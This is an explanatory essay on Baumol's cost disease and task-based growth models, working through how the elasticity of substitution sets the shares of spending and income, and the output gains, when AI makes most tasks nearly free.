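# Baumol's cost disease and bottleneck tasks in an economy run largely by AI

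## Cost disease, tasks and the question about AI

Baumol's cost disease, also called the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative price of work whose productivity (output per hour of work) grows slowly while productivity elsewhere grows fast. A haircut or a concert takes about as many hours of labour as it did generations ago, while a shirt or a car takes far fewer, so haircuts and concerts have become expensive compared with shirts and cars. People often also end up spending a larger fraction of their income on work with slow productivity growth. William Baumol, an American economist, described the effect in the 1960s. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI may make a great deal of work very cheap while still leaving some work to people.

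### The string quartet

Baumol came to the subject by studying why theatres and orchestras kept losing money. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, attributed the losses to technology. Output per hour in the American economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but live performance leaves little room for saving labour because the performer's labour is what the audience buys. Their best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. It takes four players a total of three hours of labour, and nobody has found a way to reduce that.

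A quartet player earns more than one did a century ago because other jobs pay more. A semiconductor company whose workers produce more each year can raise their pay each year. According to Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, a quartet that did not match those raises would lose its cellist to the better-paying job. So the quartet raises its fees, and because it plays no more music per hour than before, the full raise is added to the cost of the concert. A car factory avoids this increase because the labour needed per car falls each year. In an interview reprinted in Eastman School of Music's *Why we won't die of Baumol's Disease*, Baumol put that fall at more than 3 percent, enough to offset a 3 percent rise in wages.

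The Mercatus Center, a research institute in Virginia, worked through the example using Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14. Four people needed 40 minutes to play it in both 1826 and 2010, or about 2.66 hours of labour. The average production worker's hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.14 in 1826 to $26.44 in 2010. At those wages, the cost of the performance rose 23-fold, from $3.02 to $70.33, but an average worker could have paid for it with the same 2.66 hours of work in either year. Society gives up more of other goods for the concert only because it has become so much better at making them. The Mercatus Center therefore concludes that string quartets have become costlier but no less affordable. The economist John Cochrane (2019) points out that musicians still earn what they produce, because the value of an hour's playing has risen even though the physical product is the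 same.

Most economists accept the effect but disagree about its reach. When Chicago Booth polled a panel of American economists, 59 percent agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing pushes up the cost of labour-intensive services such as education and health care, or 88 percent when answers were weighted by confidence. David Cutler of Harvard was uncertain, because health care also has a lot of technological change. William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed, saying that the result could go either way, depending on the demand for labour. His objection matters little for string quartets but is central to the question about AI.

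### A larger slice, or none

If machines come to do most work at almost no cost, will the share of spending that goes to people grow or fall to zero?

Baumol once took his own argument nearly this far. In the version that New Music USA recounts, industry becomes so efficient that one week of labour, costing one dollar, meets the world's yearly demand for everything except the arts. That leaves 51 weeks of labour, and all but a dollar of the world's wealth, for concerts and plays. If AI takes the place of efficient industry, the scenario becomes a hopeful forecast in which machine-made things are so cheap that hardly anyone spends anything on them, and nearly all the money goes to people.

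The opposite forecast is just as easy to argue. A listener with unlimited free music may never buy a concert ticket, and AI may learn the remaining human jobs as well. The analogy is also incomplete, because the cellist's pay rose when factories were competing for the same workers. If factories need no workers, the cellist's pay depends entirely on how much audiences will pay to hear a person play. That could be a great deal or very little, and Baumol's account of wages gives no way to predict which.

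### Tasks, complements and substitutes

Economists break work into tasks. A task is a unit of work needed to make a product, and either people or machines can do it. In a café, the tasks include grinding beans, steaming milk, taking orders and wiping tables. Automation means moving a task from people to machines. The Mercatus Center notes that the words "lawnmower" and "dishwasher" once referred to people. A job usually includes several tasks, so a café that buys an automatic grinder has automated one task but still employs a barista.

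Two things are substitutes when one can readily take the place of the other, like a bus ride and a taxi ride across town. They are complements when people want them together, like left and right shoes. The book chapter *Baumol's Cost Disease* gives an example of complements in which everyone insists on one hour of yoga for each head of lettuce. At first a lettuce takes an hour to grow and a class takes an hour to teach, so a community with 20 hours of labour produces ten of each. Then growers learn to grow a lettuce in half an hour. The community now spends 13.3 hours on yoga and 6.7 on lettuce, and enjoys 13.3 of each. In this small example of cost disease, workers move from the activity that improved to the one that did not, and yoga's share of total spending rises from a half to two-thirds.

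The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is a number for how easily one task or good replaces another. It gives the percentage by which people shift the proportions they buy when relative prices change by 1 percent. Below 1 the two things are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. The value of 1 is the dividing line for a reason that a little arithmetic makes plain. When σ is constant, a change in relative price multiplies the ratio of spending on the two things by the price change raised to the power 1 − σ. Start with spending split equally between machine-made and human-made things, and let the machine-made ones become a hundred times cheaper relative to the others:

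| σ | Example | Share spent on machine-made things | Share spent on human-made things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lettuce and yoga | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | complements | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | dividing line | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | substitutes | 99% | 1% |

The technology is the same in every row, but people end up with almost everything or almost nothing depending on the row. The calculation leaves out the possibility that people choose a different mix of things as they grow richer. Real goods also rarely fit a single row. Recorded music has replaced live music for most listening, yet some people still pay a lot for live music.

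A second pair of terms describes who receives the money. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for people's work, and the capital share is the fraction paid to owners of machines, buildings, software and land. If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers, and $60 goes to the staff and $40 to the owners of the premises and the espresso machine, its labour share is 60 percent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also puts the US labour share at around 60 percent and describes it as remarkably stable for over a century. The labour share is easy to confuse with the share of spending on human-made things. The two are equal in some simple models, but they can differ because part of the price of a concert ticket, for example, pays for the hall rather than for anyone's work.

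### Automation as the moving of tasks

The modern way of modelling automation goes back to Joseph Zeira, an Israeli economist. Zeira (1995), in *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, treated new technology as machines that replace workers in the same job. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate the model in its barest form. Total output Y comes from combining n tasks:

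Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is the weight of that task, the weights add up to 1, and A stands for the general level of technology. If task i is still manual, one unit of labour produces one unit of it. Once someone has automated it, one unit of capital does the same. Add up the weights of the automated tasks, call the sum α, and the formula collapses to

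Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is all the capital and L all the labour. Capital then receives the share α of income and labour receives the rest. If the automated tasks carry 40 percent of the weight, owners of capital get 40 percent of income, and automating tasks worth another 10 percent takes them to 50. Growth speeds up too. Output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A, so with g at 1 percent the same step lifts growth from about 1.7 to 2 percent a year.

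This simple theory does not fit the twentieth century. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth rates and the capital share in the United States stayed roughly level for most of the last century. Some other force must have worked in labour's favour, and economists have two main explanations.

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018), research can automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have the advantage. For example, the spread of dishwashers created work for people who repair them. Automation lowers the labour share and new tasks raise it. Automation also tends to limit itself in the model, because it makes labour cheaper to use, which weakens the incentive to automate more and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, every task is eventually automated.

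The other candidate is cost disease itself. Zeira's formula implicitly assumes that σ equals 1, the middle case in the table, in which tasks keep their share of spending however cheap they get. Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1 instead. Each newly automated task then adds to capital's share of income, but the tasks that machines already do keep getting cheaper and their share of spending shrinks. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining manual tasks every year, yet labour still ends up with around two-thirds of income. The few tasks left to people are "weak links", essential and expensive, so they take up much of spending. These are bottleneck tasks, meaning that total output cannot keep growing without them.

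The simulation approaches full automation but never reaches it. Aghion and colleagues also chose a pace of automation that makes the two forces balance. They say that a different pace could shift the balance in either direction, and that economists do not know enough to say which pace is realistic. The simulation therefore shows that near-total automation and a high labour share can occur together, but not how likely this is.

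### Why the labour share matters beyond economics

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve human wishes fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but they stress that economies and states have never been able to run without people. A government has much less reason to give citizens a say if its taxes come from AI profits rather than their work, and a union has little to bargain with when the employer can switch to machines. In their scenario the labour share gradually falls toward zero, and people's say in what the economy does shrinks even if they stay rich through ownership or public payments. Others dispute the scenario, and *Why do we need social singularity?*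 (2026) criticises its mechanisms. The economic half of the argument depends heavily on the labour share falling toward zero, which conflicts with the weak-links result that labour keeps two-thirds of income in an economy run largely by AI.

There are three open questions. The first is whether the work left to people takes a rising or a vanishing share of spending as AI does the rest. The second is whether that work slows the growth of the whole economy, and by how much, since work can limit growth even when it pays well. The third is whether a large share of spending, if people keep it, gives them influence. People have leverage from their work when others would lose something important if they stopped, and a rich society could spend a lot on string quartets and still manage well if the musicians went on strike.

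## When spending shifts toward the work that stays human

Whether human work takes a rising share of spending depends on how fast its relative price rises and how buyers respond. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) worked out exactly how fast the price rises and showed how much the spending share depends on buyers' response. He wanted to explain why American city budgets kept growing even under mayors who had set out to cut waste, and he traced the growth to the kind of work cities pay for, such as teaching, policing and hospital care.

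### One sector improves and the other does not

Baumol's model divides all work into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and a stagnant sector, where it stays constant. He sorted activities by whether the buyer cares about the labour itself. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours went into making it, so the factory can cut those hours without losing customers. Parents care about class size because it determines how much of a teacher's time each child gets, so a school has much less room to cut. Baumol knew about teaching machines and closed-circuit television and still expected fairly firm limits on class size. AI may prove him wrong about teaching, but the mathematics still applies to whatever work stays stagnant.

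Write L₁ and Y₁ for the workers and the output of the stagnant sector, and L₂ and Y₂ for those of the progressive sector. At time t,

Y₁ = a · L₁

Y₂ = b · L₂ · e^(rt)

where a and b are constants and r is the yearly growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector. Baumol assumed that labour is the only cost, which he himself called "patently unrealistic". He also assumed that both sectors pay the same hourly wage, as in the cellist's case. The wage rises in step with productivity in the progressive sector, so at time t it is W · e^(rt).

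A unit of stagnant output takes 1/a hours of labour and therefore costs W · e^(rt)/a, which rises without limit. A unit of progressive output costs W/b at every date, because higher output per worker exactly offsets higher pay. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the relative cost of stagnant work:

(b/a) · e^(rt)

This ratio doesn't depend on the wage, so stagnant work becomes more expensive relative to progressive work even if pay stays constant, as long as both sectors pay the same. If r is 2 percent a year, the relative cost doubles about every 35 years and is roughly seven times as high after a century.

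### What buyers do about it

In the first of two responses Baumol considered, people keep dividing their spending between the stagnant and progressive sectors in the same proportions. As prices in the stagnant sector rise, its share of spending buys less and less, and its output shrinks toward nothing relative to the progressive sector's. He thought this was already happening to fine pottery, hand-worked furniture and made-to-measure clothes, which had become luxuries, and to stately houses, which cost so much to run that even wealthy buyers had lost interest. He expected theatres to need public support and amateurs to take over more of the cooking, woodworking and music.

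In the other response, people insist on the same mix of products whatever it costs. Higher education came close to this in Baumol's view, because families kept paying rising tuition for a degree that opened the way to attractive jobs. Workers then have to move into the stagnant sector to keep its output in proportion. If K is the number of stagnant workers per progressive worker at the start, the stagnant sector's share of all workers at time t is

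K · e^(rt) / (1 + K · e^(rt))

and total output grows at the rate

r / (1 + K · e^(rt))

The growth rate is simply r multiplied by the fraction of workers still in the progressive sector. Suppose that the workforce starts out evenly divided, so that K is 1, and that r is 2 percent:

| Year | Relative cost of stagnant work | Workers in the stagnant sector | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
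| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.0% a year |
| 50 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.5% a year |
| 100 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.2% a year |
| 200 | 55 | 98% | 0.04% a year |

Total output in this example never quite doubles, however productive the progressive sector becomes, because only the half of workers who start in that sector can move into stagnant work. Labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same wage, so the employment column also gives the stagnant sector's share of spending.

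Later work has shown that Baumol's prediction about where people work can hold without his prediction that growth fades to zero. *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2007) gives fairly weak conditions under which the economy as a whole keeps growing steadily. Workers who make consumer goods still move toward the sector with the slowest productivity growth, until in the limit it is the only such sector with substantial employment.

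In American data the drag on growth has been modest so far. According to *Baumol's Cost Disease*, growth in output per person fell from 2.25 percent a year in the twentieth century to 1 percent in the twenty-first, and the move from goods to services explains at most 0.2 percentage points of that drop. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* points out that productivity in services is hard to measure, so some work that looks stagnant in the statistics may be improving. It also notes that many services are sold to firms rather than households, and even a small improvement in such a service lowers costs in every industry that buys it.

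### The spending formula

Baumol's two cases are particular values of σ, the elasticity of substitution. Constant spending proportions correspond to a σ of 1, and a fixed mix of products corresponds to a σ of 0. The 1 − σ rule for spending follows from how quantities respond. When human-made output becomes dearer, the ratio of human-made to machine-made quantities that people buy is proportional to

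(relative price)^(−σ)

Multiplying by the relative price turns this into the ratio of spending, which is proportional to

(relative price)^(1 − σ)

Take the same hundredfold change in relative price as before, again with equal spending at the start, and follow the quantities as well.

| σ | Human-made output per unit of machine-made output, against the start | Spending on human-made output per $1 on machine-made | Human share of spending |
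|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1/4 | $25 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1/10 | $10 | 91% |
| 1 | 1/100 | $1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1/1,000 | $0.10 | 9% |

People buy relatively less human-made output in every row, but spending shifts toward it if they cut back by proportionally less than the price rose. With a hundredfold price rise and a σ of 0.3, the relative quantity falls to a quarter, so spending shifts heavily toward human work. At a σ of 1.5, the relative quantity falls to a thousandth, and the human share of spending falls sharply.

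In Baumol's labour-only economy, suppose half the workers start out playing concerts and the other half making goods, and productivity in goods rises a hundredfold. If σ is 0.3, 96 percent of workers end up as musicians, and the economy has almost twice as many concerts and nearly eight times as many goods as before. If σ is 1.5, only 9 percent end up as musicians, and concerts fall to about a fifth of their old number while goods rise about 180-fold. Total output grows far more in the second case, despite the fall in live music.

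A hundredfold change in relative cost takes about 230 years if productivity in the progressive sector grows 2 percentage points a year faster than in the rest of the economy, and about 23 years if the gap is 20 points. AI could therefore shift spending as much within one career as earlier technology would have over many generations.

Nobody knows the right σ for this purpose, but there are estimates for a related quantity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ between tasks at 0.3, relying on research into how easily firms replace labour with capital. In that research, a survey by Gechert and colleagues supports a mean estimate of 0.3, Young finds about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks because firms also move some tasks from workers to machines when wages rise, which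 makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves are.

That argument is reasonable for production, but it may not hold for consumer choices. A car needs both a body and brakes, so cheap bodies don't reduce the need for brakes. A diner can choose between a meal cooked by a machine and one cooked by a person at a hundred times the price, because either will do for dinner. Estimates drawn from cases like the car may be badly wrong about cases like the meal, which depend on whether people value work because a person did it.

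The formula also holds the list of human tasks fixed, and AI will presumably shorten it. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, where workers do the manual tasks without any capital, spending on human tasks equals labour's share of income. If β is the fraction of tasks that firms have automated, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

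(β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

At a σ of 0.5 this becomes the square of β/(1 − β), divided by K/L. If half of all tasks are automated and there is one unit of capital per worker, labour gets half of income. If AI then raises the automated fraction to 90 percent, the squared term goes from 1 to 81. Labour's share falls to 11 percent if capital per worker has grown tenfold, but rises to 55 percent if it has grown a hundredfold and to 93 percent if it has grown a thousandfold. Cost disease protects labour's share here only if capital per worker grows fast enough to offset the loss of tasks, so a burst of automation before machines become plentiful would hurt workers most.

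### Evidence from industries and computers

American price data fit the first half of Baumol's argument well. *Baumol's Cost Disease* tracks prices from 1980 to the mid-2010s. Higher education rose almost twelvefold, health care almost fivefold and restaurant meals about threefold, while clothing and household appliances stayed roughly flat. Services rose from about 40 percent of American consumer spending in 1950 to about 70 percent in 2017, while food, clothes and other non-durable goods fell from about 40 percent to 20.

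Those figures alone don't give a value for σ, because rising incomes and a σ below 1 both push spending toward human work. People buy proportionately more services as they get richer, whatever happens to prices. The same chapter gives the example of Bill Gates, who has a bigger house and nicer cars than most people but differs from them mainly in the fraction of his income he spends on travel, lawyers and assistants. This income effect also limits how far lower service prices can reduce the share of spending that goes to services. If a reform saved every American $5,000 a year on health care, people might well spend much of the money on other services, such as physiotherapy, tuition or a holiday.

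William Nordhaus, who disagreed in the Chicago Booth poll, had earlier tested Baumol's predictions in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which compared US industries with slow and fast productivity growth from 1948 to 2001. The slow industries' relative prices clearly rose, and their real output fell relative to the rest. Their share of the economy still grew over the second half of the century, which lowered overall productivity growth. Since an industry's share depends on price times quantity, the rise in relative prices must have outweighed the fall in relative output. We would expect this pattern when σ is between 0 and 1, although income effects could also have contributed.

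Computers offer a test from the opposite side, because their price has fallen far more than the prices of haircuts and restaurant meals have moved in either direction. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti looked at the share of income in US private business that owners earn from computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000.

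Computing's share fell even though firms kept giving computers new tasks, which on its own would have raised the share. If computing were an easy substitute for everything else, firms would have spent much more on it as it got cheaper, and its share would have kept rising. Jones and Tonetti interpret the fall as what a σ below 1 would produce, and they suggest that it may be informative about AI.

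I would put some weight on this, but less than a law of nature would deserve.

The series comes from data the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2024, so it reflects little of the recent spending on AI hardware. It also covers machines that mostly helped with particular tasks, whereas a system that could do nearly all the work in an office would compete with people much more directly than a spreadsheet does.

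Aghion and colleagues report that the share of American income going to capital as a whole has risen since at least 2000, while the share going to computers fell, so the income that computers lost did not go to workers. The share going to owners of cheap machines can shrink while the share going to owners of other things, such as land, buildings or firms with market power, grows.

### Spending share, labour share and pay

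Discussions of cost disease often confuse a sector's share of spending, labour's share of income (in that sector or in the whole economy) and the wage of a worker in the middle of the pay scale. The difference between the first two matters for AI, but Baumol's 1967 model doesn't capture it, because labour is the only cost in both sectors and so all income is wages.

Suppose that home care for elderly people becomes a much larger part of the economy, while machines take over lifting, night-time monitoring and paperwork:

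| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the whole economy | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Spending on care | $200 | $1,600 |
| Care's share of all spending | 20% | 40% |
| Wages paid in care | $160 | $640 |
| Labour's share of income within care | 80% | 40% |
| Care wages as a share of the whole economy's income | 16% | 16% |

Care's share of spending has doubled and labour's share within care has halved, so care workers as a group get the same fraction of national income as before. If labour's share within care had dropped to 20 percent, that fraction would have fallen even though care's share of spending had doubled. In general, labour's share of national income is the sum, over all sectors, of each sector's share of spending multiplied by labour's share within that sector.

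The table still leaves out what a care worker earns. If the number of care workers grew from four to eight, average pay rose from $40 to $80. If it grew from four to 32 because people who had lost jobs elsewhere moved into care work, average pay fell from $40 to $20. The average can also mislead, since a few highly paid specialists could earn most of the $640.

Industry data give good reason to treat spending shares and labour shares separately. Aghion and colleagues found that capital's share of income had risen in recent decades across much of the American economy, including farming, construction, car making, telecommunications and retail. Retail was one of Baumol's examples of a stagnant service that kept absorbing workers. But in education, health and government, capital's share fell considerably between 1950 and 1980 and has been stable or slightly rising since 1990.

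Capital's share of income varies widely between countries, even within a single industry. In transport equipment, such as cars and aircraft, it was more than half in the United States in 2014 and only about 20 percent in the United Kingdom. Automation probably explains only part of this difference. Car makers bought more than 56 percent of all new industrial robots in 2014, yet across industries Aghion and colleagues saw little correlation between robot adoption and the change in capital's share over the previous decade. They mention market power, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms as other possible causes, and warn against drawing firm conclusions.

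Wages can move separately from both shares, because the average wage equals labour's share of income multiplied by income per worker. If AI raised income per worker from $100,000 to $300,000 while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 30 percent, the average wage would still rise from $60,000 to $90,000.

How automation affects workers' pay depends on how much of their job machines take over. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do several complementary tasks, so automating some of them makes the rest more valuable. By contrast, he expects Uber drivers' pay to fall if self-driving cars take over the whole job. Spending on taxi rides could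 then rise a great deal, with hardly any of it going to drivers.

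## How much output rises when some tasks become almost free

Spending shares and wages describe who receives the income. They leave open how much richer the whole economy becomes when AI makes some of its tasks nearly free. Jones and Tonetti answer with a short formula. Suppose that a group of tasks takes up a share s of all spending, and that machines become able to do unlimited amounts of those tasks at no cost. If nothing else changes, total output grows by a factor of

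(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it must be below 1. National accounts give a fair idea of s, but economists disagree about σ, and the rise in output depends heavily on it.

### Where the formula comes from

A commuter who spends 20 minutes on a train and 40 minutes walking can make one trip an hour. If the train became infinitely fast, the trip would take 40 minutes and she could make 1.5 trips an hour. That equals 1/(1 − 1/3), where 1/3 is the train's original share of her time. Better trains can't raise the number any further, because she still has to walk. When σ is 0.5, the formula works the same way, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

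For other values of σ, sort all tasks into those that become free, with quantity F, and those that remain as they were, with quantity R. Total output Y then follows the rule

Y^(−k) = a · F^(−k) + b · R^(−k)

where a and b are fixed weights and k stands for (1 − σ)/σ. At a σ of 0.5, k equals 1 and each term is simply a quantity turned upside down, like minutes per trip. At a σ of 0.3, k is about 2.3. Because k is positive, a larger quantity makes its term smaller, so each term measures how much its group of tasks holds output back.

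In a competitive market each task earns what it adds to output, and under this rule a group's share of spending equals its term divided by the left-hand side. The remaining tasks therefore have the share

1 − s = b · R^(−k) / Y^(−k)

Now let F grow without limit. Its term shrinks to zero, and the new level of output, Y′, depends on the remaining tasks alone:

Y′^(−k) = b · R^(−k)

Dividing this by the old Y^(−k) gives (Y′/Y)^(−k) = 1 − s. Raising both sides to the power −1/k gives the formula, because 1/k = σ/(1 − σ). The weights a and b drop out. Earlier versions of the result, including the one by Aghion and colleagues, used the fraction of tasks that become infinitely automated. That fraction is hard to observe, whereas statisticians record what people spend.

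When σ is low, assuming an infinite amount of the cheap tasks gives almost the same output as assuming a large finite amount. If s is a third and σ is 0.3, output rises by 14 percent with twice as much of the cheap tasks, by just under 19 percent with ten times as much, and by 19 percent with an infinite amount.

### Software, office work and almost everything

Jones and Tonetti start with software, which they put at around 2 percent of American GDP. They then turn to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is a third. In their last case, 95 percent of all tasks become infinitely productive and people do the other 5 percent. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

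| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour income (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(For cognitive work at a σ of 0.3 the paper prints a gain of 18 percent, but its formula gives 19.)

Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make the economy just 2 percent richer, using the rule that making a task free raises output by that task's share of GDP. That rule works when σ is 0.5 and s is small. At a σ of 0.3, which he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent. The 2 percent share comes from figures for the publishing industry, which includes software firms, so it misses programmers who work for banks or hospitals. Counting them would raise s, but even if s were 6 percent, output would rise only about 3 percent at a σ of 0.3.

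The same arithmetic applies to existing machines. Owners of capital received 42 percent of income in American private business in 2023. If all their machines became infinitely good at what they now do, output would rise by about 26 percent at a σ of 0.3.

Automating 95 percent of tasks raises output 3.6-fold, a one-time gain equal to about 65 years of growth at 2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that could stay with people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. The 3.6-fold figure holds if the last 5 percent of tasks also make up 5 percent of spending. If they are expensive enough to make up 15 percent, output rises only about 2.3-fold.

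Most of the increase in output comes from the last tasks to become almost free. At a σ of 0.3, output rises 19 percent when tasks that account for a third of spending become almost free, and it doubles when that share goes from 95 to 99 percent. Jones concludes that growth can speed up a great deal only once people have automated the vast majority of weak links.

### What happens if something else does change

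The derivation holds the quantity of remaining work, R, constant. Jones and Tonetti state this assumption ("assuming no other changes") and present these cases as warm-up exercises before a model in which much else changes. The result depends entirely on this assumption, because once the other tasks are free, output is proportional to R. In the cognitive case, 10 percent more of the remaining work would have raised output by less than 7 percent before automation, but raises it by the full 10 percent afterwards.

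People who lose their old tasks look for new ones. In the cognitive case, half of all labour is freed. Suppose that everyone who used to do cognitive work takes up the remaining human tasks, does them as well as the people already there, and works with the same buildings and machines. Labour on those tasks doubles, and output rises by 48 percent at a σ of 0.3, compared with 19 percent if the freed workers stay idle. With the same reallocation, output doubles at a σ of 0.5.

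The difference is far larger in the 95 percent case. If people did every task at the start and then all moved to the last 5 percent, each remaining task would get 20 times as much labour, and output would rise about 72-fold. This follows from Jones and Tonetti's expression for labour concentrated on fewer tasks, in which the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ). The 3.6-fold rise is for an economy where people whose tasks are automated stop working instead of moving to the remaining tasks.

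Neither extreme is realistic. An accountant can't rewire a building without years of training, and some accountants would never be good at it. The smaller numbers in the table are a better guide to the first few years after sudden automation, and the larger ones to what an economy could reach if people had time to retrain.

Firms can also reorganise so that they need less of the scarce work. A hospital with unlimited free analysis might send nurses only to the patients who need them, and so get more care from the same staff. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for leaving out the incentive to do this. In their model a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks at once, whereas he expects companies to direct research at whichever tasks hold them back. He also points out that many people use AI as a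 partner within a task, while the model has each task done either by machines or by people. If AI makes nurses faster, R grows.

This objection is strong as far as direction goes, because nearly all the money would be in the bottleneck and companies chase money. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success, and people have long had good reasons to find cheaper ways of teaching small children. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than modeling them, and he doesn't estimate how much faster R would grow.

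Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects the list of remaining tasks altogether. It predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at whichever tasks growth requires, and that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The evidence is mainly AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which falls far short of supporting the prediction about robots. The claim about σ is also too strong, because the derivation doesn't require the remaining tasks to be human. Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a limit, and then energy's share of spending and the σ between energy and everything else would set the size of the gain.

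New goods are harder to fit into the model. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, so farming, for example, always includes tilling the soil, but the procedure changes from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor. They avoid new tasks because, when all tasks are complements, adding one could hold output back and make the economy poorer. That would be odd, since people don't usually invent products that make them worse off. They also tried a version in which inventors add new varieties of goods, each with its own tasks, but left it to later research because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

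### How well anyone knows σ

The σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose rests on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital, and those vary widely. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for three problems: journals publish some results more readily than others, some studies rely on comparisons between countries, and some ignore how firms decide on the amount of capital. Free cognitive work would multiply output by 38 if σ were 0.9, but would raise it by only 19 percent if σ were 0.3.

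Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 comes from a model that includes the materials and services that firms buy from one another. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, started from individual American factories and added up how much each factory changes its mix of workers and machines when costs change and how much business shifts between factories with different mixes. Their estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 covers only manufacturing. Their working paper of the same name, Oberfield and Raval (2014), put the American figure at about 0.7 and found substantially higher values in less-developed countries.

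All of these are upper limits on the σ between tasks, because they also count changes like a supermarket's switch to self-checkouts when cashiers' wages rise, which the formula treats as an increase in s. Nobody knows how far below these limits σ is. If σ is 0.1, free cognitive work would add less than 5 percent to output, and making 95 percent of tasks free would add 40 percent.

The model also uses one σ for every pair of tasks, and a ceiling on the average does not cap each pair.

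In 2025, Matthew Barnett published a very different estimate for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He used the pandemic, when about a third of the workforce went online, to estimate how well remote work can replace in-person work. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, his optimistic σ was 10, at which a thousandfold increase in remote workers would multiply output by 300. At his pessimistic σ of 0.5, the same increase would multiply output by 1.5 to 3, depending on how freely existing workers can move to other tasks.

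The comment gives good reasons to distrust the estimate of 10. The tasks that went online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about surgery or cleaning, and government spending propped up output at the same time. The 0.5 figure is not a safe minimum either, because it comes from a rough guess about how consumers in developing countries trade off food against other goods.

It also raises a deeper problem with every estimate of σ: a value measured on small changes may be of little use for predicting the effect of a huge one. Suppose customers can easily switch between an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs remote and on-site work in nearly fixed proportions. As remote work gets cheaper, customers switch to accounting, which uses more of it, and the economy seems very flexible. Eventually remote work is so cheap that both firms spend almost everything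 on on-site work, and further cuts in its price cause almost no more switching. In one version of this example, the measured σ starts at about 10, yet output never exceeds roughly 2.3 times its original level.

Studies of how industries buy from each other suggest that such rigid proportions are common. Atalay (2017), which the comment cites, found elasticities close to zero, and a well-known model by Baqaee and Farhi uses 0.001 between the inputs that firms buy from one another, though these numbers are very hard to estimate. Innovation, however, makes substitution easier. Coey notes that recordings became a good substitute for live quartets, Baumol's original example. A σ of 0.3 is a reasonable reading of the factory evidence, but the 19 percent gain from free cognitive work is a much rougher estimate than its two digits imply.

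### Low growth in a transformed economy

Coey (2025) had earlier raised a different objection, aimed at anyone who hears "cost disease" and concludes that AI won't change much. His example is Baumol's two-sector economy, with computer code as the progressive sector and houses as the stagnant one. The growth rate of real GDP is then

(code's share of spending × growth of code) + (houses' share of spending × growth of houses)

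If σ is below 1, code's share of spending falls toward zero, and growth fades even while the amount of code grows very quickly. If code output grows by 50 percent a year but makes up 1 percent of spending, it adds half a percentage point to growth. Coey compares this to William Nordhaus's work on lighting, where enormous improvements in people's lives mostly failed to show up in GDP. An economy with zero growth could therefore be "massively richer" than today's.

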